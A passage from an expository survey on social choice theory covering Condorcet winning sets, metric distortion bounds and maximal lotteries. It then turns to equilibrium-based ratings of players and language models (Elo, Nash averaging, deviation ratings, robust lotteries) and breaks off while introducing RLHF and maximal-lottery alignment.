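Von Neumann's minimax theorem is not enough to show that this D exists, because it requires payoffs that depend on rank in a convex way, and threshold payoffs do not. The proof of the best current bound still builds on the maximal lottery, but it replaces the minimax theorem with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that Nash equilibria exist.

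The best general bound was still five candidates in September 2026, according to *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026). Charikar, Lassota and their co-authors conjecture that three candidates always suffice. Nobody has found an election that needs four. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* presents finding one as an open problem, and a program can check any proposed answer.

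Stronger results hold if voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters prefer nearer candidates. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) proves that four candidates are enough for straight-line distance. *The Condorcet dimension of metric spaces* shows that three are enough for distance along a grid of streets. These results depend on the limit to two dimensions, because with enough dimensions, points in space can reproduce any set of ballots.

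### Fair shares in larger committees

With k seats to fill, one could argue that any group making up 1/k of the voters deserves a say over one of them. A committee is stable if, for every outside candidate, fewer than 1/k of the voters prefer that candidate to all its members. For every k above 1, some elections have no stable committee. The three parties above are an example for k = 2.

Jiang, Munagala and Wang therefore allowed a constant factor c and asked for a committee of k members such that the share of voters who prefer any one outsider is below c/k. In 2020 they proved that such a committee always exists for c = 16. The methods behind the bounds of six and five lowered this to 9.82 and then 4.91, so a committee of 100 can keep the share to about 5%. Drawing all k members at once gives a bound that shrinks only like (log k)/k. It is better to draw a few members first, then choose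 the rest for the voters left uncovered. The conjecture about three candidates is a special case of the conjecture that a share below 2/(k + 1) is always achievable. The example with three parties shows that no smaller bound can hold for k = 2.

Colinot and Newman used 4.91 to prove a theorem about tournaments that doesn't involve voters. A dominating set in a tournament is a group such that every outsider loses to at least one member. Suppose we can weight cycle-free sets of candidates so that the weights add up to c and every candidate belongs to sets with a total weight of at least 1. We can then turn each set into a bloc of voters, sized in proportion to the set's weight, who rank its members first, in the order in which they beat each other. An outsider who beats every member of a committee is ranked above the whole committee on at least 1/c of the ballots. A committee that keeps all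 outsiders below this share must therefore be a dominating set, so some dominating set has at most 4.91c members, rounded up. Colinot and Newman obtained their first, slightly weaker bound from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and noticed the connection with elections afterwards.

### A short list in place of a maximal lottery

A Condorcet winning set can be a weak justification for a choice. An author whose paper was rejected from a conference would not be satisfied to hear that fewer than half the reviewers thought it better than every accepted paper. A dominating set is a stronger justification, because each outsider fails to win a majority against some particular member. But the smallest dominating set can grow logarithmically in elections too, as it does in the random tournaments described in the previous section, because every tournament is the majority tournament of some election.

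The logarithm disappears if we let an outsider win up to a share 1/2 + ε of the votes against its strongest opponent on the list. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang proved that about π/(8ε²) candidates are then enough. Their theorem gives an approximate maximal lottery, which is a lottery over a list of this length against which no candidate wins more than a share 1/2 + ε on average. The list is also an approximately dominating set, because an outsider who wins at most that share on average must win at most that share against at least one member.

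The reason is that each voter's ranking puts all the candidates on a line:

1. Draw k candidates from a maximal lottery, and give each draw the same weight.
2. Take one voter and arrange the candidates from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, in blocks as wide as their probabilities. To this voter, the k draws are k random points on the interval.
3. The share of the points to the left of any position is close to the position itself. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, the largest excess over all positions at once is on average at most about √(π/(8k)).
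4. Average this excess over the voters. At least one possible list of k draws does no worse than expected.
5. Against the original maximal lottery, every candidate wins a share of at most 1/2. Against this list, every candidate therefore wins at most 1/2 + √(π/(8k)).

Step 3 covers every position on the line, so adding candidates does not increase the number of draws needed. For ε = 0.1, about 40 draws are enough, compared with the previous section's bound of 691 for a general zero-sum game with a million strategies. It is unclear whether 40 is close to the minimum, because the best lower bound on the length of the list is only 1/(2ε), which is 5 here.

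### How far from the best candidate can a winner be?

Rankings do not record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, and metric distortion measures how much worse the winner can be as a result. It assumes that voters and candidates are points in some unknown space, that voters prefer nearer candidates, and that the best candidate is the one with the smallest average distance to the voters. The distortion of a rule is the worst ratio between the expected average distance of its winner and that of the best candidate, over all elections and all distances that fit the ballots.

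The standard example has two voters, one who prefers A to B and one who prefers B to A. Put A at −1 and B at 1 on a line. The first voter could be at 0, indifferent between the two, and the second at 1. The average distance from the voters is then (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2 for A and (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 for B. A rule that elects A therefore has a distortion of at least 3, and by symmetry so does a rule that elects B. A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1, twice the optimum.

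So no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and even a randomized rule cannot guarantee one below 2. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a deterministic rule that achieves 3. Random dictatorship also achieves 3, and Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) that maximal lotteries do too. To see why, let O be the candidate with the lowest cost and t any distance. Call a candidate near if it is within t of O and far otherwise, and let P be the probability that the maximal lottery elects a far candidate.

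1. Suppose a voter's distance to the winner exceeds the voter's distance to O by more than t. Every near candidate is then closer to the voter than the winner is. So the winner is far, and the voter prefers all near candidates to the winner.
2. On average over the draw, at most a share P/2 of the voters are in this position. All candidates in the support have an expected margin of zero against the lottery, so its near part and its far part tie. When a far candidate wins, at most half the voters on average can prefer all near candidates. (If the lottery contains no near candidates, the same bound holds because O wins at most half the votes against the lottery.)
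3. At least a share P/2 of the voters prefer some far candidate to O. Let r be the share who do, and compare O with a far candidate drawn from the lottery, each facing a further draw. For all other voters, O beats every far candidate, while the far candidate beats only half of them on average, and O does at least as well against near ones. O is therefore ahead by at least P/2 with these voters, and behind by at most 1 − P/2 with the rest. If r were less than P/2, O would win more than half the votes against the lottery, which is impossible.
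4. A voter who prefers a far candidate to O is no farther from that candidate than from O. Since the two candidates are more than t apart, twice the voter's distance to O exceeds t.
5. So for every t, at least as many voters have a doubled distance to O above t as have an extra distance to the winner above t. Adding this up over all t, the average extra distance is at most twice the cost of O, and the total is at most three times that cost.

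### The limit for rules that see only margins

No rule that uses only the majority margins can improve on 3. Suppose there are four voters and 100 candidates, one of them called C. Two voters rank C first and put the other candidates in opposite orders. The other two voters rank C last and also put the other candidates in opposite orders. Every margin is zero whichever candidate is C, so the rule assigns the same probabilities in every case. Some candidate gets a probability of at most 1/100, and that candidate may be C.

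Suppose the first two voters are at the same point as C, every other candidate is 2 away from C, and the last two voters are 1 away from every candidate. C's average distance from the voters is then 1/2, and every other candidate's is 3/2. The winner's expected average distance is at least 1.49, which is 2.98 times the optimum. With m candidates, the ratio is 3 − 2/m. Random dictatorship has a ratio of only 2 here because it elects C half the time.

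In other elections, maximal lotteries do better than random dictatorship. Suppose that each of many voters has a different favourite and all rank Z second. Z could be the hub of a wheel with spokes of length 1, with the favourites at the rim and each voter halfway along the spoke to their favourite. Random dictatorship never elects Z, and its distortion is close to 3. A maximal lottery elects Z with certainty because Z is the Condorcet winner.

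Charikar and colleagues used this contrast. They showed that whenever a maximal lottery has a distortion close to 3, nearly half the voters must be tightly clustered around the best candidate. They then mixed the maximal lottery with RaDiUS, a rule that does well in exactly these cases. RaDiUS draws a ballot at random and elects that ballot's highest-ranked candidate from a restricted set, whose members do well enough against every rival, either directly or through a third candidate. The mixture guarantees a distortion of at most 2.753 and was the first rule to beat 3 by a fixed amount.

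### The bounds of 2026

That record lasted more than three years. Then Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently proved a bound of 2.5 for a method that tosses a coin between a maximal lottery and a rule in which voters gradually veto candidates. In September, they and four co-authors lowered the bound to 2.1248 without mixing rules, in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*.

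Their starting point was the stable lottery. For k = 2 it already has a distortion of 7/3, although it uses only how often each candidate is the favourite in each group of three. No rule that uses only the combined rankings of triples can have a lower distortion. For k = 3 the distortion is again 7/3, and for larger k it rises back towards 3, the distortion of random dictatorship.

The proof handles one voter at a time. The required inequality is false for some voters, such as those very close to the best candidate, so the proof adds a correction to each voter's contribution. The corrections cancel out over the electorate, because a random voter's favourite among k + 1 draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

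In the stable lottery's game, if a voter prefers a challenger to a share r of the lottery, the challenger beats all k draws with probability rᵏ. Cai, Frank and their co-authors replaced rᵏ with a function chosen to minimize the distortion. The main ideas of the analysis came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A computer-checked proof shows that the best possible distortion for this family of rules is between 2.12465 and 2.12466. Shah separately reached about 2.14 by choosing k at random.

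| Rule | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|
| Best rule without chance | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with a veto rule | 2.5 |
| Stable lottery, k = 2 or 3 | 2.333 |
| Stable lottery with an optimised function | 2.1248 |
| Limit for any rule | at least 2.1126 |

These figures describe the worst arrangement of voters and candidates that fits the ballots, so they do not show how the rules compare in typical elections. They are also based on average distance, which can be low even when a minority is far from the winner.

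### Drawing the winner from a short list

The guarantees hold on average over the draw, which may not reassure voters who fear an unlucky result. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, proved in February that even the worst candidate in the support of a maximal lottery has distortion below 8.124. They also asked how much randomness is needed for distortion below 3. For any ε > 0, a fixed number of equally weighted draws from a maximal lottery can achieve 3 + ε. Mixing such a list with a similar one from a stable lottery brings distortion below 3 by a fixed amount. A group could therefore publish a list whose length does not depend on the number of candidates or voters, and draw the winner from it with equal chances. Jia and Peng later showed that 164 entries are enough, with repeats allowed.

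The June survey in SIGecom Exchanges conjectured that randomizing over two candidates is enough to beat metric distortion 3 by a fixed amount. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proved this in November for lotteries that can give the two candidates different probabilities. Whether equal probabilities are enough is still open. A computer can find the best pair and its probabilities in polynomial time, but the guaranteed improvement on 3 is so small that one would have to apply the logarithm to its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in succession to bring it down to 1. If half the voters have the same first choice, the guarantee for some lottery over two candidates improves to 7/3.

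No method that lists two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in every election, as the three-party example shows. Suppose a share β of the voters prefer some outsider to both listed candidates. Let these voters be at distance 1 from every candidate they rank above both listed candidates and at distance 3 from the rest, and let all other voters be at distance 1 from every candidate. These distances fit the ballots and satisfy the triangle inequality. The voters' average distance is 1 to the outsider and 1 + 2β to each listed candidate. As the parties grow, β approaches 2/3 for every possible pair, so the distortion approaches 7/3.

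### Without distances

Utilitarian distortion drops the assumption of a shared space and supposes only that each voter's utilities for the m candidates are non-negative and add up to 1. Rules do much worse under this weaker assumption: the best possible ratio grows like m² for deterministic rules and like √m for randomized ones. Soroush Ebadian and colleagues reached the √m limit in 2024 with a stable lottery over committees of about √m candidates. Their rule elects a random member of such a committee half the time and a random candidate from the full list otherwise. On average, all but about one in √m voters like some committee member at least as much as the candidate with the highest total utility. For each of these voters, the committee members' combined utility is therefore at least that candidate's utility, and a random member provides about 1/√m of it on average. The choice from the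 full list compensates for the remaining voters. With 100 candidates, the rule guarantees at least a twentieth of the highest possible total utility.

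## How does the same equilibrium rate players and AI models?

A maximal lottery needs only a table of pairwise results, which can come from ballots, chess games, or comparisons between language models. Most rating systems reduce such a table to one number per competitor, so they cannot represent cycles. Copies of one competitor can also change the ratings of others. Methods based on equilibria avoid both problems but have other drawbacks.

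### One number per player

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a score s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)).

The log-odds of a win, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then s_i − s_j. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, uses the same formula on another scale, with 10^((r_j − r_i)/400) in place of e^(s_j − s_i). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability. With K = 32, a win between equally rated players moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. On LMArena, a public website, people enter prompts and vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. LMArena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes.

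In this model, the log-odds around any cycle add up to zero, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. Real results don't have to follow this rule. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. Each of these log-odds is about 4.6, so they add up to 13.8. Elo gives all three players the same rating and predicts an even chance in every game.

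Now add an exact copy of C and let every pair play equally often. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. B beats both versions of C and ends up about 90 points above them, while A loses to both and ends up about 90 points below. Elo now predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, although B still wins only 1% of their games.

When every pair plays equally often, a player with more wins always has a higher Elo rating. Borda's rule also ranks candidates by their wins over all opponents, so Elo shares its weakness to clones. Elo can also fail to put a Condorcet winner alone in first place. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a pentathlon in which C beats A in most events and also beats B in most events, yet A and C get the same Elo rating.

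Copies can distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time if there is one copy of B, but only about 63% if there are ten.

Cycles also occur among real players. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to results from the Go program Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version with a value network (V) beat the version with a policy network (P) in 70% of their games, P beat Zen in all of theirs, and Zen beat V in 60%. Elo wrongly made P the favourite against V, and V the favourite against Zen. Giving each player two more numbers to describe cyclic strengths corrected both predictions, but copies of a player can still distort this extended version of Elo.

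### Nash averaging

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging:

1. Enter the log-odds of player i beating player j in row i and column j of a matrix. Swapping the players reverses the sign, as in a majority margin matrix.
2. Treat the matrix as the payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game between two people who each choose a probability distribution over the players.
3. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible.
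4. Rate each player by their expected log-odds against an opponent drawn from this equilibrium.

In the 99% cycle, the equilibrium gives each player a probability of 1/3. If C has a copy, the two versions can split C's 1/3 in any way, and the equilibrium with the greatest entropy gives each 1/6. Every player's rating is 0 with or without the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that exact copies never change the ratings of others. If one player beats everyone else, the equilibrium gives that player a probability of 1, and everyone's rating is their log-odds of beating that player.

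Nash averaging is very similar to a maximal lottery. The comparison below includes the election with five voters from earlier sections, in which A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 80% and C beats A with 60%:

| | Maximal lottery | Nash averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for a win rate P | 2P − 1 | ln(P/(1 − P)) |
| Payoff for a win rate of 80% | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| Payoff for a win rate of 100% | 1 | infinite, so the data need smoothing |
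| Probabilities of A, B and C in the five-voter election | 60%, 20%, 20% | 63.1%, 18.5%, 18.5% |
| Result | the probabilities | expected payoff against them, here 0 for all three |
| If there are several equilibria | all are maximal lotteries | the one with the greatest entropy |
| Exact copies | do not affect others | do not affect others |
| Two sets of data with the same equilibrium | it remains an equilibrium when they are combined | it may not |

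Log-odds change sign when the margin does, so the equilibrium in Nash averaging is a maximal lottery in Fishburn's broad 1984 sense. The last row shows the drawback of not using the plain margins. A more visible difference is that a maximal lottery gives A three times the probability of B, whereas Nash averaging rates them equally because every candidate in the support has an expected payoff of zero.

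The ratings can also jump. In one example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1. A's results against B and C then gradually improve, as do B's against C. Everyone's rating stays at 0 as long as C still beats A. As soon as A beats C even slightly, the equilibrium consists of A alone, and B's rating drops from 0 to about −1.5.

### Rating agents by the tasks they find hardest

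Balduzzi and colleagues also applied their method to tables of scores, with one row for each agent and one column for each task. One side chooses agents to get a high score, and the other chooses tasks to keep the score low. This is the game behind Yao's principle, with agents in place of algorithms and tasks in place of inputs. An agent's rating is its expected score on the equilibrium mix of tasks, so adding copies of agents or tasks doesn't change the ratings.

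Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on 20 agents and 54 Atari video games, after rescaling the scores for each game to lie between 0 and 1. Human players tied for first place with the best programs of the time. The researchers inferred that the collection contained too many games that suit machines, and that programs had not yet surpassed people overall.

Lanctot and colleagues objected that this method ignores most of the data. When they applied it to eight Atari programs, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games, and four programs tied for first place. When they added human scores and a program that plays at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout had been in the earlier four. The result also depends on how the scores are rescaled. With raw scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on Skiing, because scores in that game are large negative numbers.

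They found the same problem with AgentBench, a benchmark that tests language models as agents in eight environments. GPT-4 was the best model in every environment except online shopping, which the equilibrium gave a weight of 86.5%. As a result, GPT-4 only tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that their method is harsh and takes away the user's control over which tasks matter.

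### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues proposed Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. The tasks don't need a common scale, because the method compares scores only within a task. An evaluator can combine the rankings with any voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues tested nine rules and recommended maximal lotteries, mainly for their consistency properties.

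A maximal lottery does not rank the agents outside its support. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues compute a maximal lottery, remove every agent with positive probability, and repeat with the rest until none are left. If this takes T rounds, an agent removed in round t scores T − t plus its probability in that round. In the earlier election with 900 voters, the lottery gives A 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2, and D loses to everyone. The first round removes A, B and C, with scores of 1.33, 1.17 and 1.5, and the second removes D, with a score of 1.

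On AgentBench, which covered 25 language models, the procedure took 17 rounds:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | 17 |
| 2 | Claude | 16 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| 4 | text-davinci-003 | 14 |
| 5 | Claude Instant | 13 |
| 6 | text-davinci-002 | 12 |
| 7 | ChatGLM | 10.56 |
| 8 | text-bison-001 | 10.43 |

A whole number means the model beat every other remaining model on a majority of the tasks on which they differed. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 left in the same round. AgentBench's overall scores for text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001 differ by only 0.07, but here they left in different rounds because text-davinci-002 was a Condorcet winner among the models remaining after the top five.

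No two of the 54 Atari games produced the same ranking of the eight programs. Rainbow came first under all nine rules, which is unsurprising because it is the Condorcet winner and also does well on simpler measures. The rules' rankings differed only in the place of A3C, the one program that learned by a fundamentally different method. Adding the human and random players hardly changed the order of the original eight.

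Lanctot and colleagues also used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, to test how well different rules predict results. They ranked 52,958 people using most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order to their ranking in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule and two forms of approval voting made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while Borda's rule made more. This supports treating games as ballots, but not maximal lotteries in particular, which were not among the rules compared and would have needed a margin matrix with about 2.8 billion entries.

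### Does the full ranking keep the lottery's properties?

Repeating the procedure preserves some properties. A Condorcet winner always ranks first, with no ties. If two sets of tasks produce the same lottery in every round, the combined set does too, because the earlier proof of population consistency applies to each round separately. The exception is when the combined set has several maximal lotteries.

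Independence of clones does not survive. Suppose the margins, in votes, are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Any such table of odd margins, including this one, can come from some set of ballots. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. The procedure removes them, and D then beats E, so D ranks above E.

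If we add a clone A′ that every voter ranks directly below A, it has probability 0 in the first round, so it stays in for the second. There A′ beats D by 3 votes, D beats E by 1 and E beats A′ by 1, which gives E 3/5 and D and A′ 1/5 each. E now ranks above D, although no voter has changed their mind about the two. The guarantee that A's clones share A's probability covers the first lottery, but the procedure removes only the clones with positive probability and leaves the others to compete again. The ranking can therefore be relied on to resist clones only in its top group.

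Soft Condorcet Optimization, an alternative method from 2024, returns a ranking directly. It scores each agent and adjusts the scores step by step so that the resulting order contradicts as few observed comparisons as possible. It can handle datasets as large as the Diplomacy games. However, it approximates the Kemeny-Young rule, which is not independent of clones, and any strict ranking of a cycle must contradict at least one majority.

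### Prompts as players

When tasks are voters, a duplicated task counts as an extra ballot. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it lets the evaluator give important tasks more weight. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) disagree in the case of open leaderboards, where anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times. A method that ignores only copies of models would still let these repeated prompts affect the ratings. Whether duplicate tasks should count depends on where the tasks come from. Repetition is informative when an evaluator has chosen the tasks deliberately, but when strangers submit them, it may only show who was most active.

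To keep copies of a prompt from affecting the ratings, prompts have to be a player's strategies again, as in Nash averaging. The newer methods use three players to avoid selecting only the hardest prompts. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a prompt or task and scores the absolute difference between the two models' results on it. The third player scores zero on a task that every model fails or every model solves, so it looks for tasks on which the models' results differ.

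This game is no longer zero-sum, because the prompt player can gain whichever model wins. So the minimax theorem doesn't apply, and different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs. A rating method must therefore choose among equilibria in a way that adding copies cannot affect.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, the weaker of the two kinds of equilibrium with a mediator described earlier. If σ is the mediator's distribution over combinations of strategies, the deviation gain of a strategy a for player p is

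δ(a) = Σ_s σ(s) [G_p(a, s_−p) − G_p(s)].

Here s is a combination of strategies, s_−p is the part that the other players choose, and G_p is player p's payoff. This is the average amount that p would gain by always playing a while the others follow the mediator. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no deviation gain is positive. The ratings are the deviation gains that this algorithm finds:

1. Choose σ to make the largest deviation gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible. This is a linear program.
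2. At least one strategy cannot have a lower gain without raising the maximum. Fix the gains of such strategies as their ratings.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies, keeping the fixed gains as they are, until every strategy has a rating.

Each round fixes at least one rating, so there are at most as many rounds as strategies. No rating is above zero. The 900-voter election can be treated as a two-player game with the majority margins as payoffs. A, B and C are then rated 0, and D is rated −0.5 because it loses to each of them by a margin of half the votes. If a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, the deviation rating is the payoff that Nash averaging uses minus the value of the game.

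The ratings are unique, though many distributions σ may lead to them. Suppose two distributions were equally good at every step but gave some strategy different gains. An equal mixture of the two would average their gains and lower the largest gain on which they differed, so neither would have been optimal.

Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the ratings because the copy has the same deviation gain as the original under every σ. Moving the copy's probability to the original doesn't change any gain either, so the achievable gains are the same as before, except that one appears twice. This repetition doesn't affect the largest gain, though it would change a sum or an average. Adding copies also changes which equilibrium has the greatest entropy. By a similar argument, adding a strategy that mixes existing ones doesn't change their ratings.

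Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Elo and a simple average produced almost the same ratings, but the deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B equal first. Each was strong on different tasks. Claude, for example, did well at generating code and Gemini at summarising. If one model had done at least as well as every other on every task, its rating would have been at least as high as theirs.

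In the equilibrium ranking of 20 agents on the Atari games, three programs tied for first place and human players came seventh, up from 18th by average score. Reaction speed helps in many of these games, but people did relatively well in some that were hard for the programs.

The ties are the main practical drawback. A four-way tie doesn't help someone who has to choose one model, but using an average to choose requires assuming how much each task matters. Marris and colleagues also tested whether their ratings help to improve a population of strategies, by repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with random new ones. Both deviation ratings and simple averages brought the population closer to equilibrium in a small zero-sum poker game, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game that was not zero-sum.

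### Equilibrium ratings of language models

Liu and colleagues choose a particular equilibrium. In their version, the players who choose models are a king and a rebel, and the rebel loses a full point for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always choosing it while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies.

A standard way to select a Nash equilibrium starts with every player choosing uniformly at random and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs. With two strategies, A and B, each starts with probability 1/2. Adding nine copies of B raises the combined starting probability of B and its copies to 10/11, and the path may then lead to a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual entropy, which treats all strategies as equally distinct, with what they call affinity entropy, which accounts for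 how similar the strategies' payoffs are. With exact copies, affinity entropy is highest when each distinct strategy has the same total probability, however its copies share it, so B and its copies together start with 1/2 again.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 17 models and 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the rankings changed, so having a unique equilibrium is not enough to keep them stable.

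The experiment shows that the method resists duplicated prompts, but it is poor evidence about which model was best. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model, and Liu and colleagues warn that models may prefer their own answers. The equilibrium also relies heavily on a few prompts that separate the leading models, a milder form of the problem Lanctot and colleagues found in Nash averaging.

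A simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests that duplicated prompts could also affect which skills developers improve. They gave models several separate skills and repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding prompts that best separated the average pair of models increased this specialisation. Under equilibrium ratings, new models improved at different skills in turn. Real developers have goals besides a high rating, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

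### When the best lottery fails a group

A maximal lottery is based on preferences averaged over all voters, so it can choose a model that does badly for some of them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Hadi Khalaf and co-authors, illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 1 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Among Spanish speakers, the percentages are the same except that 80% prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If 51% of users are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it.

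Khalaf and co-authors propose a robust lottery that protects against changes in the sizes of the groups. Let M_k be the margin matrix of group k and w_k its share of the users, so that the combined margins are M(w) = Σ_k w_k M_k. The robust lottery solves

max over p of (min over w of (min over q of p′M(w)q)),

where w ranges over all shares that one can reach by moving at most a fraction ρ of the users from some groups to others. With ρ = 0, this is an ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, a single group could make up the whole population, so the lottery maximises the guarantee for the group that fares worst. The problem is still a linear program, and its size grows with the number of models times the number of groups. An evaluator can add further conditions, such as a limit on the average cost of using the models.

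In the example with ρ = 1, the solution gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3. In either group, this lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons against any single model, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3 in both groups, even though both prefer model 1 to model 2. This lowers the minimum win rate among English speakers, where always choosing model 1 would win at least half the comparisons against any model.

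The robust lottery still puts a Condorcet winner first if that model beats every other in all groups. Adding weaker clones, meaning variants that do no better than the original against any opponent, also leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, apart from ties. This matters on leaderboards where developers enter several variants of one model. However, the robust lottery loses population consistency, because the group that fares worst can change when two populations are combined.

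Khalaf and co-authors tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt:

| Language | Votes |
|---|---|
| English | 26,172 |
| Polish | 4,842 |
| Russian | 3,530 |
| Chinese | 2,565 |

The ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery in an earlier draft of the paper gave it 36.3%, DeepSeek R1 29.7%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27.4% and Claude Opus 4 6.7%.

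Khalaf and co-authors then computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ increased, the win rate improved for the language group that fared worst and fell slightly for the one that fared best. The ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about six percentage points lower on the test votes than on the votes used to compute it. With ρ = 1, the gap was about two points, so the robust lottery depended less on chance features of the sample. Increasing ρ also helped the worst-off groups in HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons by people who had stated their ethnicity.

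The evidence that speakers of different languages prefer different models is weaker. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement on LMArena, two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. But the pair with the most disagreement, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had only 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. With so few votes, some of these opposite majorities could easily be due to chance.

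Khalaf and co-authors give a formula for choosing ρ when only the group sizes are uncertain. For four groups and 37,109 votes, ρ is about 0.024 at 95% confidence. The formula assumes that the margins within each group are known exactly, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty from having only five Chinese votes on a pair. A ρ close to 1 therefore needs a different justification, such as an expected change in who uses the models or a judgment that a small group deserves the same protection as a large one.

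## What happens when a language model is trained towards a maximal lottery?

Developers train language models on the same kind of pairwise judgements that leaderboards use to rank them. For each prompt, the candidates are the possible answers and the voters are the people who compare them. The trained model is a lottery because it gives each answer some probability. The usual training method ranks answers much as Borda's rule would, so it has the same weakness to clones. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced in 2023, trains the model towards the maximal lottery instead.

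### One score for every answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. In the first, people see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each answer y a score r(y). In the second stage, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, without letting it move too far from the model they started with, known as the reference model. If π(y) is the new probability of answer y and μ(y) its probability under the reference model, training maximises

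Σ_y π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π, μ), where KL(π, μ) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/μ(y)).

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and μ are the same and grows as they differ more. The best π gives each answer y a probability proportional to μ(y)e^(r(y)/λ), so when λ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why these scores follow Borda's rule. Suppose that we know exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, that the reward model can give any answer any score, and that both answers in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) brings an improvement, so y's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn answer must equal its actual win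 rate. The predicted rate rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. This actual win rate is y's Borda score, with each rival weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show what can go wrong with five people who name their favourite colour:

| People | Ranking |
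|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
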